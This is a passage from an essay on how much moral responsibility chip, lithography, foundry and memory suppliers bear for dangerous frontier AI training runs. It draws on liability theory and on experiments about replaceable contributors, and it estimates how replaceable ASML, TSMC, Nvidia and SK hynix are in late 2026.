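By the same principle, the but-for test can fail when contributors are redundant. In an example from Lando and Schweizer, two firms can pollute a river. Either firm's pollution alone kills 70 fish, and both together kill 100. Each fish is worth one unit, and each firm can prevent its pollution for 49. If both pollute, a court that applies the but-for test charges each firm only for the 30 extra fish it killed. Each would rather pay 30 than spend 49, so both may go on polluting, although preventing all the damage would cost 98 and save 100. Under the Shapley value, each firm would pay 50, which is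 just enough to make prevention worthwhile. When all the suppliers are necessary, the but-for test does not undercharge them in this way, because removing any one of them would have prevented all the harm.

For frontier training, the difficult part is deciding what counts as due care. A court can ask whether a captain looked at his radar, but no comparable standard exists for how thoroughly a memory maker should investigate an AI developer two steps down the chain. Lando and Schweizer's result assumes that courts have already set the standard at the level that minimizes total costs. If they set it too low, every supplier could comply and pay nothing while the risk remained high.

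### Worthwhile projects that nobody supplies

Charging each firm for the whole harm can also stop projects that are worth their risks. Four suppliers all refuse to sell for the same reason if each weighs 100 deaths against the 40 lives it would save. Suppose the four gains are 40, 40, 30 and 20, a total of 130, and the expected harm is still 100. Higher prices can't persuade the firms to sell, because each would be charged 100, so together they would need 400 to break even, and the project produces only 130.

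Equal shares can cause the same problem, though it is easier to fix. The firm that gains 20 would refuse to bear 25, but the others would together come out 35 ahead and could pay it the missing 5. Whenever the total gains exceed the harm, shares that add up to the harm leave enough money to satisfy everyone. Bargaining could still fail if the firm demanded most of the surplus.

Lando and Schweizer similarly warn that making a firm liable for much more than it contributed can distort how much of an activity it undertakes. But whether a blocked project is a loss depends on whether its gains could have justified the harm. Four companies' profits of 130 might not justify an expected harm of 100 if the harm consists of strangers' deaths. If the run is wrong whatever the companies earn from it, a rule that makes all four refuse causes no loss.

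Zimmerman's view does not require a rule that every firm pay for the whole harm, because a supplier can be fully responsible for a justified run without deserving blame for it.

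## Experiments on how people treat replaceable contributors

Under Lepora and Goodin's framework, a memory maker with two rivals eager to replace it is less to blame for a dangerous run than a lithography company with none. Zimmerman would hold both companies fully responsible if they were equally well informed. Philosophers often settle such disagreements by appealing to people's intuitions about cases, and psychologists have tested non-philosophers' intuitions about replaceable contributors. Economists have studied what people do when they expect someone else to cause the harm anyway. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment about chip suppliers.

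### One carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked participants to imagine villages that build ships. Each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, and any of them may be too busy to help. Participants saw which three people had built a ship and how many others in the village could have taken each one's place. They rated how responsible each of the three was for the ship. The hardware case is similar because a run needs all four inputs and some suppliers have more rivals than others.

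Wu and Gerstenberg's model assumes that people imagine the carpenter saying no and the village then asking the other carpenters one by one. The village fails to build the ship only if all of them say no as well, so

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here n is the number of stand-ins and pᵢ is the probability that stand-in i is available. The more replaceable the carpenter is, the less responsible they should seem. With one stand-in who has a 5 percent chance of being available, replaceability is 1 − 0.95, or 0.05. With two who each have a 50 percent chance, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The number of stand-ins alone can mislead, since four with a 5 percent chance each give a replaceability of only 0.19.

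Extra tailors don't change the carpenter's responsibility, because the calculation for the carpenter assumes that the blacksmith and the tailor still help. Under the Shapley value, by contrast, the lithography supplier's share rose when more fabricators entered the market.

The first experiment had 100 participants. Half judged craftspeople, and the other half judged gears in a machine that needed one blue, one green and one yellow gear, with spare gears as the stand-ins. Each contributor had between zero and three stand-ins, and participants gave their ratings on sliders from 0 to 100. Ratings fell as the number of stand-ins rose, and the first stand-in made the most difference. The model fitted the ratings of people best when each stand-in had a 40 percent chance of being available, and those of gears when each spare had a 25 percent chance of working. Its predictions then come to:

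| Stand-ins | Predicted rating, people | Predicted rating, gears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 86 |
| One | 77 | 75 |
| Two | 70 | 67 |
| Three | 66 | 62 |

The model best fit the judgments of 32 of the 50 participants who judged people. For the other 18, the best fit was a rule that makes all three craftspeople equally responsible, however many stand-ins they have. One participant wrote that a ship needs all three professions, so the three people "share an equal part" in its success. This is essentially the argument for treating indispensable suppliers alike.

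On average, participants gave each craftsperson about 74 out of 100, so the three ratings for a single ship totaled more than 200. This total doesn't necessarily support Zimmerman against those who think shares must add up to a whole, because each craftsperson had a separate slider and the ratings didn't have to total 100. A participant who believed in shares could have used 74 to mean "a lot."

### Busy stand-ins and willing contributors

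The first experiment did not show whether participants were thinking about replacement. They might have been spreading responsibility over everyone in the picture, and Chockler and Halpern's measure also falls most sharply with the first stand-in. Wu and Gerstenberg ran a second experiment, with 100 new participants, that also showed how busy each stand-in was. The average rating was 69.5 for a craftsperson with four busy stand-ins and 63.3 for one with four readily available stand-ins. Among the 50 participants who judged people, the full model fitted 26 best, equal responsibility fitted 17, and a version that included the number of stand-ins but not how busy they were fitted only seven.

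In the third experiment, 100 Stanford undergraduates also learned how busy the actual contributors had been. One psychological theory implies that a carpenter who was almost certain to help is less responsible, because it is hard to imagine them saying no. Kaiserman's formula similarly implies that the supplier most likely to refuse contributes the most by supplying. The students instead tended to give higher ratings to readily available contributors. The effect was clear for gears but too weak to be reliable for people, perhaps because participants interpreted being busy differently. Some thought busy craftspeople would have put less effort into the ship, while others may have seen being busy as a sign of skill.

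Replaceability lowered ratings in all three experiments, but not by much. If the fit from the first experiment holds at the extreme, even a craftsperson who would certainly have been replaced gets a rating of about 60, compared with 88 for one who had no possible replacement. The Shapley value gave a much larger gap in the example with one lithography supplier and three designers, 41.8 percent to 2.7 percent. The ratings are closer to the view that every firm that knowingly equips a wrongful run bears substantial blame, and an irreplaceable firm somewhat more.

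But these results support that view only indirectly, because the outcome, a ship, was good and the ratings may not have been about morality. Wu and Gerstenberg describe their model as one of causal responsibility, which fits the results for gears, since people don't blame gears. They expect people to blame someone less for a harmful outcome the more likely it is that another person would have done the same. They did not test this, and they cite earlier research in which people's blame for bad actions was more extreme than their praise for good ones.

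### Teams that need everyone and teams that need one

In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe an experiment they published with Ro'i Zultan in 2013. Participants judged contestants in an imaginary game show. Each contestant had to click a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out. In some teams everyone had to succeed, in others one success was enough, and some had a mixture of the two rules.

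The researchers expected ratings to depend on how close a player came to changing the result, which they measured with Chockler and Halpern's formula, and on how necessary the player had seemed beforehand. They called the second factor criticality:

criticality = 1 − P(team wins | player fails) / P(team wins | player succeeds)

When every member must succeed, the team can't win if one player fails, so that player's criticality is 1 regardless of team size. When one success is enough and the player's only teammate has a 50% chance of succeeding, the player's criticality is 1 − 0.5/1, or 0.5. It falls further as the team grows.

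Both factors raised ratings, and a weighted combination of them accounted for 81 percent of the variation. Criticality sometimes outweighed the power to change the result. When both members of a two-person team failed, participants held a player more responsible for the loss if the team had needed both successes than if it had needed only one, even though the player's success would have won the game only in the second case.

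The four hardware suppliers can be described as either kind of team. If their task is to equip the run, all four must deliver, so ASML's criticality is 1. If their task is to prevent the run, one refusal is enough. Suppose each of the other three has an even chance of refusing. The probability that at least one refuses is 7/8, so ASML's criticality is 1 − 7/8, or 1/8. People who think of ASML as helping to equip a dangerous run might therefore hold it more responsible than people who think of it as one of four firms that failed to stop the run. ASML's conduct is the same under both descriptions, so such a difference would be a reason to distrust the ratings.

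### Blame for companies

Most of these experiments are about individuals, but in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues asked 144 participants to judge companies. The participants read about an oil spill based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, with invented names. One company made all the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another installed it and a third owned it. Participants first rated how much each company was to blame from 0 to 100, then divided 100 percent of the blame among the three.

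| | Company that decided | Company that installed | Company that owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 79 | 61 | 46 |
| Separate ratings, rescaled to total 100 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| Participants' division of 100 percent | 44 | 32 | 22 |
| Division by the court in the real case | 67 | 30 | 3 |

The separate ratings add up to 186, but when rescaled they nearly match the shares participants gave when they had to divide a fixed total. People seem able to express the same judgment in either form. The totals therefore depend on how the researcher asks the question, so they can't show whether responsibility must add up to 100 percent.

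The developer of a dangerous run resembles the company that made the decisions, and the hardware suppliers are more like the company that installed the rig. If people judged these companies the same way, they would blame the suppliers less than the developer, but still a good deal.

Gantman and colleagues suggest that people may be lenient toward those who carry out a decision because the decider could have found someone else to do it. This remains a conjecture because their story mentions no other installer. They also acknowledge that participants may have thought the installer did not know about the danger, or had less power than the company presumably paying it.

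In another of their experiments, with 164 participants, a company's chairman decides on a profitable program and the vice president carries it out. The program harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. Participants rated the chairman's responsibility at 73 for the harm and only 29 for the help, and the vice president's at 64 for the harm and 54 for the help. Gantman and colleagues take the vice president's smaller gap as a sign that people see those who carry out decisions less as moral agents. But the vice president's rating for the harm was only nine points below the chairman's, so carrying out someone else's decision did little to reduce the blame.

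### A mouse or ten euros

Ratings measure what people think of others, but the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested what people do themselves when money is at stake. In their experiment, published in *Morals and Markets* (2013), participants could save a laboratory mouse from being gassed or take money and let it die. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46.0 percent of the participants who decided alone took €10. In another condition, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this condition, 72.2 percent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less.

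According to *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, people in markets with many traders may excuse themselves by saying "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." This excuse can't explain the result for one buyer and one seller, because the mouse lived if either of them refused.

Bartling and colleagues found a better explanation. The participants who decided alone did so once, while the traders bargained for ten rounds and counted as willing if they accepted €10 or less in any of them. Bartling and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. They first reproduced the original gap, with 41.2 percent willing to accept 10 francs or less in a single decision alone and 74.5 percent in ten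 rounds of trading. When they gave both groups the same number of rounds, the gap nearly disappeared:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Trading | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The remaining difference of five points over ten rounds could easily be due to chance. Among participants who decided without a market, the increase came entirely from people who changed their minds between rounds, many of whom refused a low price in one round and accepted it in another. Repetition may matter for chip suppliers too, because a firm that considers each order separately has many opportunities to lower its standards.

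### Eight people, any one of whom is enough

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested more directly whether people act differently when someone else may do the harm anyway. They assigned eight mice to each group of eight participants. Each participant chose whether to take €10 without knowing what the others would do, and all eight mice died if anyone took the money. Refusing saved the mice only if the other seven participants also refused.

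In these groups, 58.6 percent of participants took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of those who decided alone about one mouse, and every mouse in every group died. People who thought they were less likely to make a difference took the money more often. The comparison may understate the effect because the groups had more lives at stake. Falk and colleagues estimate from participants' choices and beliefs that only 8.9 percent would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had decided alone.

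The same pattern appeared when participants chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7 percent took the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed all eight donations, 58.3 percent did, and the figure rose to 70.8 percent when the same groups decided again. The excuse was strongest when participants decided in turn and could see what had happened so far. Of the 153 people who learned that someone had already destroyed the donation, 145 took the money.

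In the charity groups that decided simultaneously, the chance that seven randomly chosen participants would all refuse the money was about 0.2 percent, and participants greatly overestimated their chance of making a difference. Uninvolved observers made about the same mistake. Because the actual chance was so low, almost everyone who took the money could truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing, but this was true only because so many others were willing to take it. Designers A, B and C are in the same position when each excuses its sale by pointing to the next designer.

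In the mouse experiment, 17.9 percent of the participants who were certain that they could not save the mice still turned down the money. Some may have been confused about the rules, but others presumably accepted something like Solzhenitsyn's principle of not taking part in evil.

The groups of eight resemble several designers, any one of whom could equip a run, but they are a poor model of the four necessary inputs, where one refusal would prevent the harm. An irreplaceable supplier can't say that someone else would sell in its place, but it might assume that someone else would refuse if the run were really dangerous. If each of the other three independently has an even chance of refusing, at least one would refuse seven times out of eight. All four could reason this way and sell, and none of these experiments tested whether people do.

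### When the excuse works

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in a series of experiments. Their results are consistent with the idea that a clear social norm can limit the excuse's effect. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they report that participants did not use the excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise have done so.

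Norms are not always enough. In some experimental markets, people fell back on the excuse even though they agreed with a norm against it.

### What the findings can show about right and wrong

If most people take the money when others will take it too, this shows that "someone else would have done it" is a tempting excuse, but not that it is a good one. Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud, said that Enron would have found someone else if he had refused. Falk and colleagues report that he added "but that doesn't excuse it," and compared the argument to defending a murder by saying that someone else would have committed it.

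People's ratings of others are better evidence than their own conduct, because raters usually have nothing to gain. Ratings are useful for checking claims that an intuition is obvious. Of 50 people, 18 judged replaceable and irreplaceable craftspeople alike and 32 did not. Anyone who says it is obvious that an irreplaceable supplier is more responsible, or obvious that it isn't, has to explain this split. But a majority can be mistaken, and Gantman and colleagues warn against treating their participants' ratings as a guide to how people ought to assign blame.

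People judged replaceable gears less responsible, much as they did replaceable craftspeople, so the intuition may come from how people think about causes in general. Showing that a replaceable supplier deserves less blame requires a further argument, such as the one about the reasons a supplier ignored.

### From individuals to firms

Among these cases, people judged companies only in Gantman and colleagues' oil spill, and none of the experiments on conduct involved a firm deciding whether to sell. The participants in the mouse and charity experiments were mostly students choosing whether to take a small sum. A chip designer that refuses an order could lose far more, including a customer that may never return. It also has more time to investigate whether its rivals have enough capacity to replace it, so it has less excuse for guessing.

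Having many people involved in a company's decisions could make the excuse of being replaceable more or less tempting. An engineer who objects to a sale may expect a colleague to take over the work, and a manager may expect the board to approve the sale anyway. But if the sale needs everyone's approval, each of them could stop it. Falk and colleagues recommend that organizations make individual members responsible for decisions rather than let responsibility spread across a group.

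There is anecdotal evidence that large institutions use the same argument. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would gladly take Britain's place, with fewer scruples. Such examples show that officials think the argument is worth making in public, but not whether it affected their decisions.

For chip suppliers, the finding about norms may matter most, because no settled norm condemns selling accelerators or memory to AI developers. If firms behave like the participants in Bartling and Özdemir's experiments, a chip designer with eager rivals is in the situation where the excuse that someone else would make the sale works best. A norm against supplying hardware for dangerous training runs might weaken that excuse, even if the designer remained just as easy to replace.

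## How replaceable each hardware input is in late 2026

A chip designer that says a rival would make the sale instead is assuming that the rival has a working product and enough spare capacity. In late 2026 many rivals have the product, but few have much spare capacity. The consequences differ among the four inputs, because a company that owns factories removes their capacity from the market when it stops selling, while a company that only designs chips leaves its manufacturer free to serve other customers.

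### Lithography

ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines, and it has none to spare. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 low-NA EUV systems, the current standard type. It plans to add 30 percent for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85, and is considering another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. In October, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that ASML no longer expected even these increases to meet demand fully. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) says customers are already eager to secure orders for 2030.

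ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not expect a competitor soon. The headline of TechCrunch's May 2026 interview with him, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, quotes him as saying "No one is coming for us." He argues that printing one image is only a start, because a chipmaker needs a machine that prints enormous numbers of them quickly, cheaply and with nanometer accuracy. ASML made its first EUV image 30 years ago and then took 20 more years to develop a manufacturing system, even though 80 percent of the machine built on earlier knowledge and products.

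He was answering a question about Substrate, a San Francisco startup that has raised more than $100 million to build a rival machine. Another American startup, xLight, is developing a new light source for ASML's own machines, so its success would not give chipmakers a second supplier.

Fouquet has an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but most of the outside evidence supports him. In July 2026, reports that China had begun mass-producing lithography machines sent ASML's shares down by more than 8 percent in a day. Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group was making immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print through a layer of water. These were not EUV machines. Aishengna reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

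ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines a year, so five machines would be less than 4 percent of its annual output. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) adds that the first Chinese machines are for testing on production lines and that many of their critical parts come from Japan. The machines reportedly print 28-nanometer-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometers with repeated exposures. If they work, they could help China make more AI chips of an older generation.

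China's EUV program is much further from producing chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. According to Tom's Hardware, the government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, described it as three to five years from mass production. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, so a machine using the 15-watt source would need about forty times as long for each exposure.

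Fouquet said the facts pointed to very little Chinese progress, if any. This is probably too dismissive, since a working prototype is some progress. But *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. The investment bank UBS agrees, according to *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (TrendForce, 2026).

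AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reaches a similar date from ASML's history. The industry began commercial EUV development in 1997, and TSMC began commercial production of 5-nanometer chips with EUV 23 years later, in 2020. If China's effort began between 2015 and 2021 and takes as long, it would reach the same milestone between 2038 and 2044. A second estimate matches the Chinese prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, which came 14 and 12 years before TSMC's 5-nanometer production. This gives 2037 to 2039.

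Both methods rely on the history of a single company. Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked for ASML, and former ASML staff helped build the prototype. AI could also speed up the research, which the forecast calls a large source of uncertainty. But ASML could rely on optics and laser companies that were already the world's best, and Chinese suppliers have much less experience. In March 2026, Patel predicted that China would have pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030, which is earlier than most predictions. ASML had such machines from 2006 but didn't bring them into commercial production until 2019.

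Even a successful Chinese machine might not help TSMC much, because China's own chipmakers would want the first ones. And ten machines as good as ASML's would support less than three gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, at Patel's rate of three and a half machines per gigawatt.

ASML's maintenance services are slightly easier to replace than its machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers have used independent engineers and gray-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

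### Leading-edge fabrication

TSMC has competitors, but their market shares are small. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 72.5 percent of foundry revenue (revenue from making chips for other companies), according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include chips made with older processes, so they probably understate TSMC's lead in accelerators.

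TSMC could not make up for the loss of one of its own factories, let alone the loss of a competitor. Orders for AI chips kept its 3-nanometer and 5/4-nanometer lines full, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, a Taiwanese report on the same figures. TSMC's revenue for the quarter was nearly $40.2 billion, and Samsung's foundry revenue was $3.26 billion. If Samsung doubled its foundry business and gave all the new capacity to TSMC's customers, it would replace about 8 percent of what TSMC sells. Samsung also raised its prices for advanced processes, which it would be unlikely to do if many of its machines were idle.

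Intel can run a leading-edge process in volume. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is making some of its own processors on its 18A process with ASML's newest type of EUV machine. But this does not show that Intel has spare capacity to make another company's accelerators, and relying on these machines makes Intel as dependent on ASML as TSMC is.

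SMIC's revenue is close to Samsung's, but its technology is far behind. According to the AI Futures Project, China's most advanced process is still 7 nanometers, which TSMC reached in 2018. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, and the Dutch government controls its access to the DUV machines it would need to expand. Aishengna hopes to build about 25 machines by the end of 2027, which would add about a seventh to the 180 DUV machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. SMIC could supply chips for some Chinese training runs, but it could not make Rubin.

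A designer also cannot send the same design files to another manufacturer. Each manufacturer's process has its own rules, so engineers have to lay out the chip again and test it, which probably takes a year or more. Building a new factory takes even longer and requires EUV machines.

The supply of EUV machines limits how fast anyone could replace TSMC. If ASML carries out both of its planned expansions, it will make about 195 low-NA EUV machines in 2027 and 2028 combined, compared with the 250 to 300 EUV machines that Patel counted worldwide in March 2026. If TSMC stopped and ASML sent its new machines to Samsung and Intel, those companies could have much of the equipment they need by 2029. They would still have to build the factories, train the staff and get enough working chips from each wafer, and memory makers would be competing for the same machines. Replacing TSMC seems possible within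 five years but not within one.

### Accelerator designs

A developer that lost access to Nvidia's chips would have alternatives, because Nvidia's strongest rivals already have products. Google has trained its Gemini models on its own accelerators, called TPUs. Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centers, and AMD sells accelerators to other companies, as Nvidia does.

If Nvidia stopped selling, Google, Amazon or AMD could order more of the chips they had already designed. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so TSMC would have empty lines and the memory makers would have unsold stacks, and both would look for new customers. The other chip designers therefore have more room to expand than Samsung's foundry does, although they too need scarce memory and production lines that are already full. Since a wafer can take six months to become finished chips, the first extra accelerators could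 arrive within a year.

The replacements might be less efficient. As a simple model,

share of lost computing replaced = share of freed wafers that rivals use × rival's training per wafer / Nvidia's training per wafer

If rivals took over 90 percent of Nvidia's wafers in the first year, and their chips did 80 percent as much training per wafer, they would replace 72 percent of the lost computing. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a designer's rivals need suitable designs more than they need factories. Developers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and rivals might need a different type of memory from the one memory makers had prepared for Rubin.

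Huawei could not take over these wafers. It relies on Chinese manufacturing, so it shares SMIC's limits. It may be able to replace Nvidia for some Chinese developers, as Meituan's training of LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia hardware suggests, but it probably could not supply the hardware for a large part of the world's training within a year or two.

If Nvidia refused only one developer, that developer might turn to Google or AMD without any manufacturer having to change its plans. The same would be true if AMD refused, since Nvidia could replace it. Of the four inputs, accelerator designs are the one for which the claim "someone else will supply it" is most often true.

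### High-bandwidth memory

Three companies make practically all the HBM in use. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts SK hynix at 50 percent and Micron at 18 percent. These shares add up to 101 percent, presumably because of rounding, and leave no measurable share for the Chinese maker CXMT.

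A setback at SK hynix gives some idea of how well Samsung can substitute for it. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), a Korean news report, says that SK hynix had trouble with the data signals of HBM4, the type that Rubin uses. This delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. Samsung had begun shipping HBM4 in February, and in July it expected its HBM4 revenue to more than triple in the third quarter. The investment firm Bernstein estimates HBM revenue for that quarter at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, which would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the current boom.

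One HBM maker can gain substantially on another within a few quarters. But SK hynix, though late, was still a supplier, and its HBM revenue grew by 11 percent in the quarter. Nvidia had also changed Rubin's schedule, so some of the demand could be met later.

The market shares are uncertain. Bernstein puts growth in Samsung's HBM revenue at 33 percent in the third quarter, so its figures imply nearly equal second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix. The other estimate for the second quarter gives SK hynix 50 percent of the market and Samsung 33 percent. Bernstein uses regional export statistics, which may explain part of the difference.

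For capacity, the best guide is a UBS forecast that counts storage instead of revenue. It gives Samsung 41 percent of HBM shipments in 2027 and SK hynix 39 percent. If Micron supplies the rest, the loss of any one maker would require the following from the other two:

| Maker that stops selling | Share of HBM lost | Extra output needed from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 41% | 69% |
| SK hynix | 39% | 64% |
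| Micron | 20% | 25% |

Nobody seems to have that much idle capacity. Hsiao (2026) reported in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that SK hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent in the third quarter and long-term agreements with 14 major customers. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such high prices if they could turn to a competitor with unused factories.

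Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that price ceilings in long-term contracts apply to about half of all purchases of DRAM, the memory used to make HBM.

Phone and computer makers are buying much of the other half. IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent in 2026 because memory is scarce. The uncommitted half is therefore not idle, though memory makers could divert it to other buyers.

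Suppose the industry makes 100 units of memory, of which 50 are committed to AI, and a maker of 30 units stops selling. The remaining makers produce 70. If they filled all 50 units of AI orders, including the departed maker's, phone and computer makers would get 20 units instead of 50. In theory, then, the three makers can replace one another as AI suppliers, provided that they sell less to other customers.

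In practice they could do so only slowly. IDC's figure covers all memory, and a line that makes phone memory cannot simply switch to HBM, because the maker needs equipment to stack the chips and each customer has to approve the product. During its HBM4 delay, SK hynix moved some capacity from HBM to ordinary memory, which is easier than the reverse. Contracts also slow replacement, because a maker that has promised its output to one AI company cannot freely give it to another. Losing SK hynix or Samsung would probably mean much less HBM within a few months, though the other makers could probably replace either one within two or three years.

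CXMT can't replace much of the other DRAM makers' supply in the short run. The three large makers and the Taiwanese companies that 박 lists earned about 90 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, so CXMT and everyone else had at most about 10 percent. CXMT cannot buy EUV machines, and it is among the companies waiting for Aishengna's unproven DUV machines. It may become a useful supplier to Chinese developers within five years, but it is unlikely to replace SK hynix for Nvidia.

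### Replaceability over one, five and ten years

The table gives rough estimates of the chance that other companies could restore today's supply if one company stopped selling at the end of 2026 and everyone else carried on. Nobody seems to have published such figures.

| Company that stops selling | Replaced within one year (estimate) | Within five years (estimate) | Within ten years (estimate) |
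|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, for EUV machines | Close to 0 | Under 5% | 5–20% |
| TSMC | Under 5% | 40–70% | 80–95% |
| SK hynix | 15–40% | 80–95% | Over 95% |
| Nvidia | 30–60% | Over 95% | Over 95% |

The ten-year figure for ASML is the least certain. It could be too low if AI greatly speeds up Chinese research or ASML's refusal leads other governments to pay for a competitor. It could be too high because a replacement would have to make dozens of reliable machines a year, and UBS and the experts Jo consulted doubt that China will have even one viable machine by then.

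For training at today's scale, ASML is the hardest to replace, followed by TSMC, a large memory maker and Nvidia. TSMC is nearly as hard to replace as ASML over one year, but much closer to the memory makers over ten. If ASML refused to sell machines, it would still take much longer to affect training than if TSMC refused to make chips, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have.

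The figures also assume that a company stops all sales. A gigawatt of Rubin chips would occupy little more than 1 percent of the world's EUV machines for a year. If SK hynix refused to supply one such project, Samsung and Micron could probably supply it by making other customers wait. If TSMC refused, a determined designer might get Samsung or Intel to make enough chips, though probably not within a year. A supplier that refuses only one project is therefore probably easier to replace than the table suggests. ASML is again the exception, since it has no rival that could put the project ahead of other customers.

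If the outcome is any frontier training anywhere, it is much easier to achieve. Developers could train models next year on accelerators they already own, even if all four companies stopped selling. Over a longer period, Google's TPUs could replace Nvidia's chips for some runs, and any two memory makers could supply the memory. TSMC would also be easier to replace, because Samsung, Intel or even SMIC might make enough chips for a smaller run. The four companies stay in the same order of replaceability, but TSMC is closer to the memory makers and the gap between ASML and the rest is wider, because Samsung, Intel and SMIC all rely on ASML's machines.
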